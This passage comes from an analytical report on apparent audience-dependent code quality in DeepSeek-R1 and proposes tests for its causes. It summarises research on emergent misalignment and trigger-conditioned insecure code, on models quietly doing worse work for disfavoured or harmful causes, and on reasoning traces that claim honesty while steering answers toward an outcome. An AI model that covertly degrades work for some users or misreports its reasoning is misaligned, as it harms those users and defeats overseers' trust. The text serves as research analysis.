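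The distilled model also offers evidence on whether ratings cause such gaps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four stages in R1's training. DeepSeek tuned the model on about 800,000 examples in the third stage and added rewards based on preferences only in the fourth. Naseh and colleagues report that DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples for the distillation. If these are the same examples, the preference rewards in R1's last stage cannot have caused the distilled model's gap. Ratings could still have influenced it indirectly, through earlier DeepSeek models that supplied some of the examples.

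### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike based its explanation on an experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 simple requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, malicious answers made up 20% of the total on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

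Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, describes several comparison models that help to show which features of the training data mattered.

| Training examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw not mentioned | Sometimes malicious |
| Secure code | Not malicious |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, with a legitimate reason | Almost never malicious |
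| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Malicious only when the trigger appears |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost never malicious |
| Number sequences with associations such as 666 | Sometimes malicious, if the question's format resembles the training data |

The row with the legitimate reason helps isolate the cause, because the code was still insecure but writing it no longer wronged the user. This result fits Evans's proposed explanation that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, since a malicious assistant would be more likely than a well-meaning one to hide a flaw in a beginner's code. The assistant could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but no training example discourages malice elsewhere.

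The effect does not depend on prior instruction tuning. Evans reported that base models tuned on the same data became more misaligned than assistants when he and his colleagues tested both in the same format. The effect does vary between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Two firms have reported an audience gap in Qwen3-Coder, a later relative of that Qwen model.

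The LessWrong post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports that repeating the training produced a model whose answers sounded much more human than GPT-4o's. It suggests instead that the training removed the restraints on the original text predictor without making it malicious. Evans replied that the important comparison was with the control models, which had also become less coherent but not malicious. The post acknowledges that it cannot easily explain the results for secure code and for number sequences. Evans has the stronger argument, though loss of restraint may still account for some of the odd behaviour.

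In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later broke GPT-4o's internal activations down into about 2.1 million features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it suppressed them. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused misalignment, as training on insecure code had. Training on wrong answers also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Further training on 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

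In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Tuning on harmful advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned, and steering a single feature in one well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned. As a control, steering randomly chosen features that had also become more active during the harmful training produced almost no misalignment, so the result was not just due to disturbing the model.

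Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Hostile articles about Falun Gong may therefore be less likely to make a model misaligned than hostile example answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because pretraining uses far more text than the experiment did.

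### Whether political training has the same effect

CrowdStrike's explanation differs from these experiments in three ways. Betley and colleagues trained models on bad code, while political training consists mostly of answers about politics. The misbehaviour in their experiment spread from code to opinions, the opposite direction to the one CrowdStrike proposes. R1's code is also said to get worse only when certain names appear.

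The version with a trigger is a partial precedent for the last point, because it shows that a model can be malicious on some prompts and normal on others. But in that experiment, the training data paired the trigger with insecure code. Nobody has suggested that DeepSeek censored R1 by training it on insecure code paired with the word "Tibet".

It is less clear whether political answers count as bad behaviour in the relevant sense. A typical censored answer from R1 is a polite statement that Taiwan has always been part of China. That doesn't obviously wrong the user, so training on such answers might have no more effect than training on insecure code written for a legitimate reason. But a misleading answer to a sincere question resembles the subtly wrong advice that did cause emergent misalignment. Finding out would require training models on political answers and testing the code they write.

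The closest experiments so far support the first half of CrowdStrike's explanation. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, factually defensible, right-leaning answers. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment moved to the right as well. Tuning it on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. A model tuned on a preference for country music became more extreme still, scoring 0.65 on a test of hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

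Even harmless training data can have side effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of a Qwen model tuned to support different sets of sports teams. Their political answers changed too, for no clear reason. A developer that trains a model on approved political answers should therefore expect side effects, though it may not be able to predict where they will appear.

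There is no comparable evidence for the second half, that the political association makes the model's work worse. The models that Graham and colleagues tuned scored within one percentage point of the original on maths problems. That counts against a general loss of ability, but the models were not solving the problems for any political group. A model could do equally well on them and still write worse code for a group for which it had learned negative associations.

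An investigator could test the analogy without training a model. If mentioning Tibet brings out a malicious persona in R1, the malice should also appear outside its code. The investigator could put "for a financial institution based in Tibet" in the system prompt, ask the neutral questions that Betley and colleagues used, and compare the answers with those for a bank in Tyrol. Distinguishing a 2% rate of malicious answers from a 0.5% rate would take about 860 answers per arm. If the answers were equally benign, emergent misalignment would be an unlikely cause, although a narrower association could still affect the code.

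### Political features inside the models

Researchers have found signs of political training in the internal activations of Chinese models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model of similar size, looking for features that only one of them had. One feature in Qwen controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the feature produced propaganda, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. Steering had almost no effect on Llama.

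They found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from an updated R1. This adds less support than it seems to, because DeepSeek built the distilled model on a Qwen model, which may already have had the feature. The same method also revealed a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, so political features are not unique to Chinese models. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether deliberate training or ordinary data produced these features.

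Jiralerspong and Bricken's results offer little direct support for CrowdStrike's explanation. The main feature concerns agreement with the party, which is different from a negative view of the people the party opposes. Qwen also had a feature related to Falun Gong, but steering it had no consistent effect. They did not test code, so nobody knows whether either feature affects code quality.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to imitate a second model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on politically sensitive Chinese topics was four to five standard deviations above that on ordinary prompts. For an early DeepSeek model of the same size, it was only one to two. A comparison of the base and tuned versions of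 Llama 2 showed no such spike. The researchers conclude that the difference in Qwen comes from training after the base model, but they warn that this kind of comparison cannot show whether anyone intended it.

Political bias can also remain after a model stops refusing. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested two models alongside community versions that no longer refuse. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored their answers about sovereignty from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's).

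| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's model, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| NVIDIA's model, no refusals | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, no refusals | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

NVIDIA's model hardly changed, and its results still differed greatly between the two scripts. Qwen's answers moved towards Taipei's position, but the version without refusals still usually agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The problem was specific to Taiwan, since all four models scored at least 0.92 on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, whatever the script or language.

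Ko did not test code either, but the result shows that a model's refusals and its political views can be at least partly separate. This matters for the refusal route because a model that has stopped refusing requests for Taiwan might still treat them differently. The NVIDIA result shows that an American company's model can favour Beijing in some conditions. Ordinary training text could be responsible, since Ko found that web pages in simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as pages in traditional characters. But NVIDIA also tuned its model partly on data from Chinese models, and Ko's results do not show which source mattered more.

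### Measuring the gap at each checkpoint

The most direct test is to give the same tasks, modifiers and placebos to several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and see when the gap appears. Outsiders cannot do this for every stage of R1's training, but DeepSeek has published enough related models for a rough version of the test.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Likely source of a gap |
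|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | Pretraining text |
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers and proper format | Pretraining text or these rewards |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Training as a general assistant | Any of DeepSeek's training except R1's own stages |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Example answers, task rewards and preference rewards | Any stage |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1's example answers, added to Meta's model | Meta's training or DeepSeek's examples |

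R1-Zero is especially useful because DeepSeek trained it without example answers or preference ratings. If its code shows as large a gap as R1's, neither of these is needed to explain the gap. If only R1 shows a gap, refusal training, preference ratings and political training all remain possible causes. R1-Zero is a separate branch from the same base model, so the comparison does not isolate a single step of R1's training.

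DeepSeek-V3 can help test the political explanation. It censored only 13.4% of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues had chosen because R1 censored them. Selecting prompts this way exaggerates the difference between the models, but V3 does seem to censor less. If the training that makes R1 censor also makes its code worse for some audiences, V3 should show a smaller gap in code quality between audiences.

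Showing that tuning widened the gap between audiences takes more data than detecting a gap in one model. Suppose the base model has a flaw rate of 19% for both Tibet and the placebo, and the tuned model has rates of 27.2% for Tibet and 19% for the placebo. Detecting the tuned model's gap alone takes about 410 answers per arm, while showing that tuning widened the gap takes about 770 in each of the four arms. If the tuned rates are instead 27.2% and 22.8%, and the base rate is 22.8% for both audiences, showing that tuning widened the gap takes about 2,940 answers per arm.

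The conclusion can also depend on whether the investigator compares percentage points or odds. A base model will usually write more flawed code than the assistant tuned from it. Suppose that mentioning Tibet multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1.6 in both. If the base model's starting rate is 50%, mentioning Tibet would raise it to about 61%, a gap of about 11 points. If the assistant's starting rate is 19%, the gap would be only about 8 points. An investigator who compared percentage points would conclude that tuning had reduced the bias, even though the effect on the odds was the same. Reporting the odds ratios as well avoids this mistake.

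Models with published intermediate checkpoints allow a cleaner test of the ratings route. The Allen Institute for AI tuned Tülu 3 in three stages, first on example answers, then on preferences and finally on tasks with checkable answers, and released the model from each stage. If the code for apparent beginners got worse between the first and second stages, preference training would be the likely cause. The result would apply only to Tülu, but it would show whether preference training can have this effect at all.

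### Steering the model and retraining it

A political feature found in a model may not affect the code it writes. To test whether it does, an investigator would steer the model away from the feature while it wrote programs for Tibet and for the placebos, then have a grader score the programs blind. If the feature causes the gap, code for Tibet should improve and code for the placebos should stay about the same. Steering the model towards the feature on a neutral request should also make its code worse.

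Steering can also make a model's code worse for every audience. Steering random features, as Vetter and colleagues did, is a good control for this. The investigator should also choose the steering strength on separate tasks, since trying many strengths on the test itself would produce some apparent successes by chance. If steering has no effect, that is evidence against the chosen feature, but another could still be responsible. The toxic persona is an obvious candidate. Checking whether it becomes more active when "Tyrol" changes to "Tibet" would test CrowdStrike's account fairly directly, without the model having to write any code.

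Retraining is slower but gives stronger evidence. The investigator would tune three copies of one base model on the same general data, adding a different set of answers about Tibet for each copy. One copy would learn answers that follow Beijing's line, another would learn neutral answers to the same questions, and the third would learn to refuse those questions politely. None of the added examples would contain code. Graham and colleagues used a similar design. They had a language model write the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each question together, so that the answers differed in little except their politics.

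If only the copy trained on Beijing's answers then wrote worse code for Tibet, the political content would be the cause. If only the copy trained to refuse did so, the cause would be refusal training. If all three did equally badly, the cause might be the base model or the repeated mention of Tibet. Repeating the experiment with an invented place would rule out the base model's existing associations with the name. As with retraining on shuffled place names, the investigator would need several copies of each kind, and should compare the gaps between copies instead of treating each program they write as independent evidence.

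The experiment need not use much training data, since 30 examples were enough to make a small model censor questions about Taiwan. But it would show only that such training can make code worse, not that it did so in R1. The nearest available comparison for R1 itself is R1-1776, a version from the US company Perplexity that is meant to answer political questions without censorship. An investigator could give both models CrowdStrike's 50 tasks with the same modifiers. If the gap were just as large in R1-1776, it could not depend on the censorship that Perplexity removed. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because a few hundred harmless examples can reverse emergent misalignment even when they are unrelated to the original problem.

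## Testing whether the model infers that the requester is bad

Training may give a model negative associations with a group, but these alone don't explain why its work for the group would get worse. At least two mechanisms could turn them into bad code when the model answers.

The model might judge the requester, the beneficiary or the purpose to be bad and therefore do worse work than it could, as a builder might do a careless job for a client he despised. Calling this disapproval means only that the model would rate the group badly if asked and that its work varies with that rating, whether or not it has feelings.

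Or the model might treat the prompt as the opening of a scene in which bad work fits, and continue the scene. Text about a terrorist group's computers probably comes mostly from news about hacking and from thrillers, where software often fails. A model that continues such a scene is predicting text from the mood of the whole prompt, as a base model does, without judging the requester. The Slashdot reader who suggested that DeepSeek-R1 inferred a wish for bad things and fulfilled it was describing this kind of continuation.

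The third explanation Slashdot relays is that a model infers it should write flawed code when told that a region is rebellious, which could have either meaning. CrowdStrike never called Tibet rebellious in its prompts, so R1 would have had to make that judgement itself.

If the model writes worse code because it disapproves of the requester, the worst code should go to the groups it rates lowest morally. The code should improve if the prompt gives a good purpose, such as running a children's hospital, but scene continuation predicts the same improvement because a hospital also makes the scene less sinister. The two explanations predict different results when the client is admirable but the wording is sinister. For example, if the client is a clinic that treats survivors of terrorist bombings, disapproval predicts normal code, while scene continuation predicts worse code because the prompt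 still mentions terrorism and bombs.

The kind of flaw may also help distinguish disapproval from a villain's scene. Fictional villains usually want their own systems to be secure, so a model continuing a scene about terrorists would not obviously leave out a password check. It might instead write code that harms other people, such as a program that secretly collects data. Disapproval would more naturally lead to flaws that hurt the client. R1's website for Uyghurs exposed its own users' data, which fits disapproval better than a villain's scene, but ordinary carelessness could have caused the same flaw.

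### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

If a model's opinion of a beneficiary affects its work, the model should do better work when success would lead to something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this in June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and six Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.2.

The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes saved people of a certain religion or nationality, some saved animals, and others were government policies. The researchers used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside as a check. Most of the preferences were unsurprising, such as elephants over cockroaches. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa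 much more highly than people from Western Europe.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two texts in both orders without being given the outcomes, and the majority decided.

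Three further tests checked whether anything could change the quality of the writing. One added an instruction to make the greatest possible effort. Another told the model it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The third used a harmful cause, such as research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups, and compared the resulting text with text written for a competition with no sponsor. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the text from the first prompt won.

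| First prompt, compared with second | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2 (48.7 to 53.6) | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Effort instruction, no effort instruction | 76.8 (71.8 to 81.8) | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class", "skilled" | 61.2 (57.1 to 65.7) | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
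| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5 (35.7 to 45.3) | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and none of the seven models wrote significantly better for them on any of the four tasks. Any effect must be small, because the judges called ties in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Even at the top of the interval, 53.6%, the preferred outcome would win only about three more pairs per 100 than it lost. The effort instruction shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

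Turning on reasoning for the essays did not change the result. A commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing.

However, the low-ranked outcomes were mostly not bad. In three of the four categories, even the lowest-ranked outcomes saved a life, such as one Norwegian's or one jellyfish's. A low rank there means only that the model prefers other outcomes, not that it disapproves of this one. Only the policies included things a model might oppose, such as a national ban on abortion. When Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs into ten groups by ranking gap, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the group with the largest gaps. They attribute this entirely to policies and suggest that the models wrote worse for the ones they ranked lowest. With ten groups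 to compare, the 57.3% result could be chance.

The harmful causes had a clearer effect, about a third the size of the effort instruction's. Zhou and Ackerman had removed the refusals, so this effect came from models that agreed to do the work but did it worse. Their texts were on average 15 to 25 words shorter in the three tasks other than translation, and the grant abstracts included less about risks and measurable results. The models gave no warning of this, but the prompts had told them not to mention the sponsor.

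The effect is less certain for essays and postmortems, whose intervals include 50%. Distraction may explain part of it, because the harmful prompt contained an extra sentence about what the sponsor would fund. A description of a harmless cause of the same length would have been a better control. Since a plan for ethnic bioweapons is both immoral and lurid, the result is consistent with scene continuation as well as disapproval.

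In this experiment, a plainly harmful purpose lowered the quality of the work, but mild dislike of a beneficiary did not. So a model probably would not write worse for a group merely because it likes that group less than others.

Code may be different. Zhou and Ackerman first tried standard tests, including the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and found that even a strong instruction to make an effort did not raise the scores. The models solved 57.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5% for dispreferred ones and 57.3% with no outcome. Similarly, gersonkroiz found that R1 solved programming problems normally for an unsavoury fictional company. But a program can pass every test and still be insecure, so a model can take less care without failing the task. Security may therefore vary with the model's care, as the quality of an essay does.

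### Preferences, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked at refusals and advice as well as performance. They asked five frontier models from two unnamed companies to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations. The models' preferences were very consistent and predicted their behaviour in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, all five models recommended the ones they preferred, and more often refused to advise when the choice involved recipients they liked less.

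Slama and colleagues measured performance with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two models were significantly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. A third tended to be less accurate, and the remaining two showed no significant relationship. The differences were tiny. One of the two models that did better for preferred recipients scored 89.5% for those it preferred most and 88.9% for those it preferred least, on 9,427 questions.

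Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, using only the five most and five least preferred recipients. They found no significant difference on 53 general research tasks or 16 hacking challenges, but warned that they could have missed small effects. Each arm had 1,325 runs for the research tasks and 400 for the hacking challenges. If the runs were independent and the models succeeded half the time, the study could reliably detect gaps of at least about 5 points on the research tasks and 10 points on the hacking challenges. It would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for the Islamic State, but might have missed one the size of the 4.4-point gap for Tibet.

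These results suggest that preferences affect advice and refusals more readily than the quality of work. R1 reportedly showed the reverse pattern with Tibet, refusing none of those requests outright but writing worse code. This is evidence against disapproval as the cause of the Tibet gap, but it is weak, because asking for advice on a donation invites an opinion in a way that asking for payment code does not.

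An experiment on persistence suggests the opposite. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. It counted each model's attempts before giving up, and separately asked the model how much it would like the recipient to receive a donation. Models tended to make more attempts when their stated preference for the recipient was stronger, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

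With only about 16 recipients, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so the result is clear only for Claude. Persistence is also an imperfect measure of quality. Giving up early on a payment to a recipient that seems doubtful may be sensible caution, and a model that hesitates to move money might still write good code. But the experiment does show that a model can put less effort into a task without refusing it. All three models refused outright when the recipient was a charity linked to Hamas.

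### Whether distrust makes a model less competent

A model might treat a user's claims as mistaken or dishonest without disapproving of the user. If this distrust alone made models less competent, any group with a suspicious reputation might get worse code, even if the model did not judge the group to be bad. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, October 2026) provided some evidence on this.

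Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations, each with two possible final answers. Both answers did what the user asked, but only the trusting one relied on a claim that the model could not check. In one conversation, a user wants to overwrite a shared copy of some code and says that the other volunteers have already deleted their own copies. The trusting answer gives the plain command, while the distrustful one gives a version that stops if somebody else has added new work.

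Lasnier and colleagues used 1,800 of these conversations to find a steering direction for each layer of a model. Steering with these directions made the trusting answer more likely, and reversing them made the distrustful answer more likely. An LLM judge compared steered and unsteered answers on the remaining 200 conversations. By this measure, the method worked on all six models they tried, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

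Steering towards distrust made the models safer. At the strongest setting, a Llama model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. Malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output succeeded against a Qwen model 7.1% of the time, down from 33.6%.

Lasnier and colleagues checked whether steering had made the models worse at everything by testing them on science questions, difficult reasoning, software tool use and customer service. With moderate steering in either direction, the average score stayed within 2.7 points of the unsteered score. Most models also did only slightly worse on harmless agent tasks, but the strongest distrust setting caused larger drops, especially for the Olmo models.

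Moderate distrust therefore does not seem to make a model much less competent in general. However, an average over four tests could still hide a larger loss on one of them, and 2.7 points is not negligible compared with the 4.4-point gap for Tibet. None of the four tests measured code security, which distrust could even improve, since the distrustful command in the example above is the safer one.

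Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may also capture related traits such as doubt. They found them almost unrelated to known directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

An investigator could apply the method to Qwen3-Coder, the model with the best evidence of a gap, by steering it towards trust while it writes the same app for an American defence contractor and for a neutral customer. If only the contractor's app became more secure, distrust would probably be part of the cause. The investigator would have to report refusals separately here too, because most of Lasnier and colleagues' models carried out more harmful requests when steered towards trust.

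### What the Islamic State result suggests

The highest flaw rate in the Post's story, 42.1%, was for the Islamic State, while requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code. We would expect this order if R1 writes worse code for requesters it disapproves of. Most people regard the Islamic State as harmful, and R1's training text presumably describes it that way in both English and Chinese. The harmful causes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also resemble the Islamic State much more than a bank in Tibet.

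The ranking fits a Chinese government directive less well, because Taiwan and Falun Gong would be more obvious targets than the Islamic State. A directive is still possible, since China bans the Islamic State too, as Tom's Hardware points out. The ranking is also uncertain, because R1 refused most requests for the Islamic State.

CrowdStrike told the Post that Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, but this doesn't show whether they would write worse code for the group if they agreed to help. An investigator could test this with a version of a Western model that no longer refuses. If that version wrote worse code for the Islamic State than for the placebos, some or all of R1's gap for that group would need no explanation specific to China.

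Tibet is harder to explain this way, because "based in Tibet" describes a location and not anyone's conduct. A Tibetan bank has done nothing wrong by ordinary moral standards, so R1 could treat it as a bad requester only if training had biased the model against Tibet. The gaps for the Islamic State and for Tibet may therefore have different causes, even though they come from the same experiment. Averaging them into one "political" effect would hide this.

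CrowdStrike may already have the data for a rough test of scene continuation. Its full list of modifiers includes "for a cybersecurity company" and two variants, in which the company tracks either "malicious hackers" or "Chinese hackers". A company that tracks malicious hackers is a respectable client in a sinister setting, so scene continuation predicts worse code for it than for the plain cybersecurity company, while disapproval does not. If only the company tracking Chinese hackers got worse code, politics would be the likelier cause. Each phrase appeared in 2,250 requests per model, enough to detect a difference of about three points if the answers were independent. The word "hackers" might also remind the model to be careful about security, which would complicate the comparison.

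### What a reasoning trace can show

Recent work shows that reasoning traces often leave out real influences on a model's output and sometimes contain denials of them, so reading the trace may not settle whether the model inferred that the requester is bad.

In the main experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the rule. If a model ignored the bet, its estimates would send the donation to the good cause about half the time. The donation went to the good cause about 90% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 58% of the time with GPT-5.6.

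In its traces, Claude often promised an honest estimate while revising the figure until it favored the good cause. In one trace, Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots, called several lower figures its honest estimate, and finished at 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million. Gemini and Qwen models were more likely to say openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

Traces from one model may thus be much more informative than traces from another. An investigator could first give the giraffe question to the model under test and check whether its traces mention an influence that the numbers prove. Reading the original trace, where possible, is also important because many companies publish only a summary. For Claude Opus 4.8, Betley and colleagues found that the summaries mentioned the influence more often than the original traces did, partly because the summaries left out some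 of the claims of honesty. Anyone who runs R1's weights can read its full traces.

The reasons a model gives for refusing can be just as misleading. Some of the models Slama and colleagues tested refused to answer BoolQ questions on the grounds that helping in a competition would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that they actually refused because of who the recipient was.

Betley and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest share of answers that an influence must have affected. Applied to code, it compares the flaw rate with the modifier, f₁, to the flaw rate without it, f₀:

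share affected = (f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

The formula assumes that the modifier never improves an answer and that every affected answer is flawed. For Tibet, with rates of 27.2% and 22.8%, the share of affected answers is 5.7%, or about 14 of 250. The flaws in about four in five of the 68 flawed programs would therefore have nothing to do with Tibet, and most of the traces for those 68 programs would contain nothing relevant even if R1's traces were completely accurate. For the Islamic State, 25% of answers are affected, and they make up about three in five of the flawed programs, so those traces are a better place to look.

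The investigator can then count the flawed programs whose traces express disapproval. If there are only two or three for Tibet, when about 14 answers must have been affected, the count cannot show whether the traces omit the influence of disapproval or the flaws have another cause.

A trace that expresses disapproval is not proof either, because Gupta and colleagues found that a model can mention an audience without doing worse work for it. The R1 trace that called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" mentioned both "ethical implications" and possible policies, so it doesn't show which concern, if either, affected R1's behaviour.

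Editing the trace gives better evidence. The investigator stops R1 just after it writes a sentence expressing disapproval, deletes that sentence, and lets the model finish the trace and the program many times. For comparison, the investigator repeats the procedure with the sentence left in, and again with a neutral sentence of similar length in its place. If the code is more secure without the disapproving sentence, what the model wrote about the group affected its work. If nothing changes, the disapproval might still influence the code in a way that doesn't depend on that sentence.

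### Changing the purpose, the label and the group

Other tests don't need reasoning traces. The simplest is to state a good purpose in the request. The investigator compares code for a children's hospital "run by the Falun Gong" with code for a children's hospital run by a placebo group, then repeats the comparison for a warehouse. If R1 writes worse code because it infers that Falun Gong would misuse the software, the gap in quality between the groups should be smaller for the hospital. If it has learned to link the name with poor code, or if somebody trained it to give the group worse code whatever the purpose, the gap should be about the same for both buildings. The test compares gaps rather than raw code quality because hospital software may be harder to write for any group.

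A good purpose may not offset a model's very low rating of a client. For example, the Islamic State also runs hospitals, and a model might object to helping with those too. The result is therefore more informative for groups in the middle of the model's ranking than for those at the bottom.

The next test keeps the organisation's name the same and changes its moral label. An invented organisation works best because the model has no earlier associations with it. The table shows what each version of the hypothesis that the model infers the requester is bad predicts, compared with a placebo of similar length.

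| Modifier | Disapproval | Scene continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "for the Velmora Society, a terrorist group" | Worse code | Worse code |
| "for the Velmora Society, a famine relief charity" | No change | Little change |
| "for a clinic that treats survivors of terrorist bombings" | No change | Worse code |
| "for a lender that overcharges pensioners" | Worse code | Little change |

Only the last two rows separate the explanations, so they need the most data. Several phrases of each kind would be better than one.

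With real groups, a false label may not work because the model's training data may contradict it, so two true descriptions are safer. One prompt could say that China has banned Falun Gong, and another that China has imprisoned its members. The second prompt should produce better code if the model favors people presented as victims, but it could produce worse code if sinister wording matters. Both descriptions might trigger behavior from the model's political training, so a similar pair about a movement banned in another country would be a useful control.

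The most thorough test is to measure the model's opinion of many groups and see whether it predicts the quality of the code. Slama and colleagues provide a template. In separate conversations, the investigator shows the model pairs of groups, asks which it prefers, and uses the choices to rate each group. The investigator can also ask which group does more harm, because the incentive study suggests that preference alone has little effect. The investigator then uses the same groups in the coding prompts and calculates the correlation between each group's rating and the flaw rate of the code written for it.

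Testing whether flaw rates correlate with the model's ratings requires many groups. CrowdStrike used eight places and groups, and with only eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Forty groups with 250 answers each would be much better. Suppose the true flaw rates differ between groups with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and their correlation with the model's ratings has an absolute value of 0.6. Random error in the measured rates would reduce the correlation to about 0.46, but the test would still have roughly an 85% chance of detecting it.

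A correlation between a model's ratings of groups and the flaw rates in its code could have other causes. Groups that the model rates badly may also have rarer names, or appear more often in text about hacking. Including groups that models rate differently reduces this problem. For example, R1 may rate Falun Gong lower than an American model does, and the American model may rate some other group lower than R1 does. If disapproval causes the gap, each model's own ratings should predict its flaw rates better than the other model's ratings do. If both sets of ratings predict R1's flaws equally well, the cause may be something about the groups' names that affects every model.

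## Testing for a deliberate directive

Unlike the other three explanations, a deliberate directive requires somebody to have decided that certain audiences should get worse work. An investigator can't tell what anyone decided from a flawed program alone, so they also have to look at documents and at how the company runs the model.

### What each form of directive would leave behind

A directive could start as a law or as a company's private policy. Either one affects a model only when somebody carries it out, for example by adding a hidden instruction, sending certain requests to a weaker model, or training the model to do worse work when a prompt contains a trigger.

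| Form | Traces it would leave |
|---|---|
| Law or government order | Published rules, official correspondence or leaks, and similar gaps in models from several companies |
| Company policy | Internal guidelines, instructions to raters, accounts from former employees |
| Hidden instruction | A gap in the company's service but not in the raw weights, which may start or stop suddenly. The model may also repeat the instruction to a user |
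| Routing to a weaker model | A gap only in the service, with answers that match the weaker model's style, speed and typical mistakes |
| Training with a trigger | A gap that remains in the raw weights, and training examples that pair the trigger with bad work |

Booz Allen's results are some evidence against a general order to Chinese companies, because the gap for US government users was large in Qwen3-Coder and absent in Kimi K2.5. But the companies might have carried out the same order differently, or only some of them might have received one.

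### What the Chinese rules require

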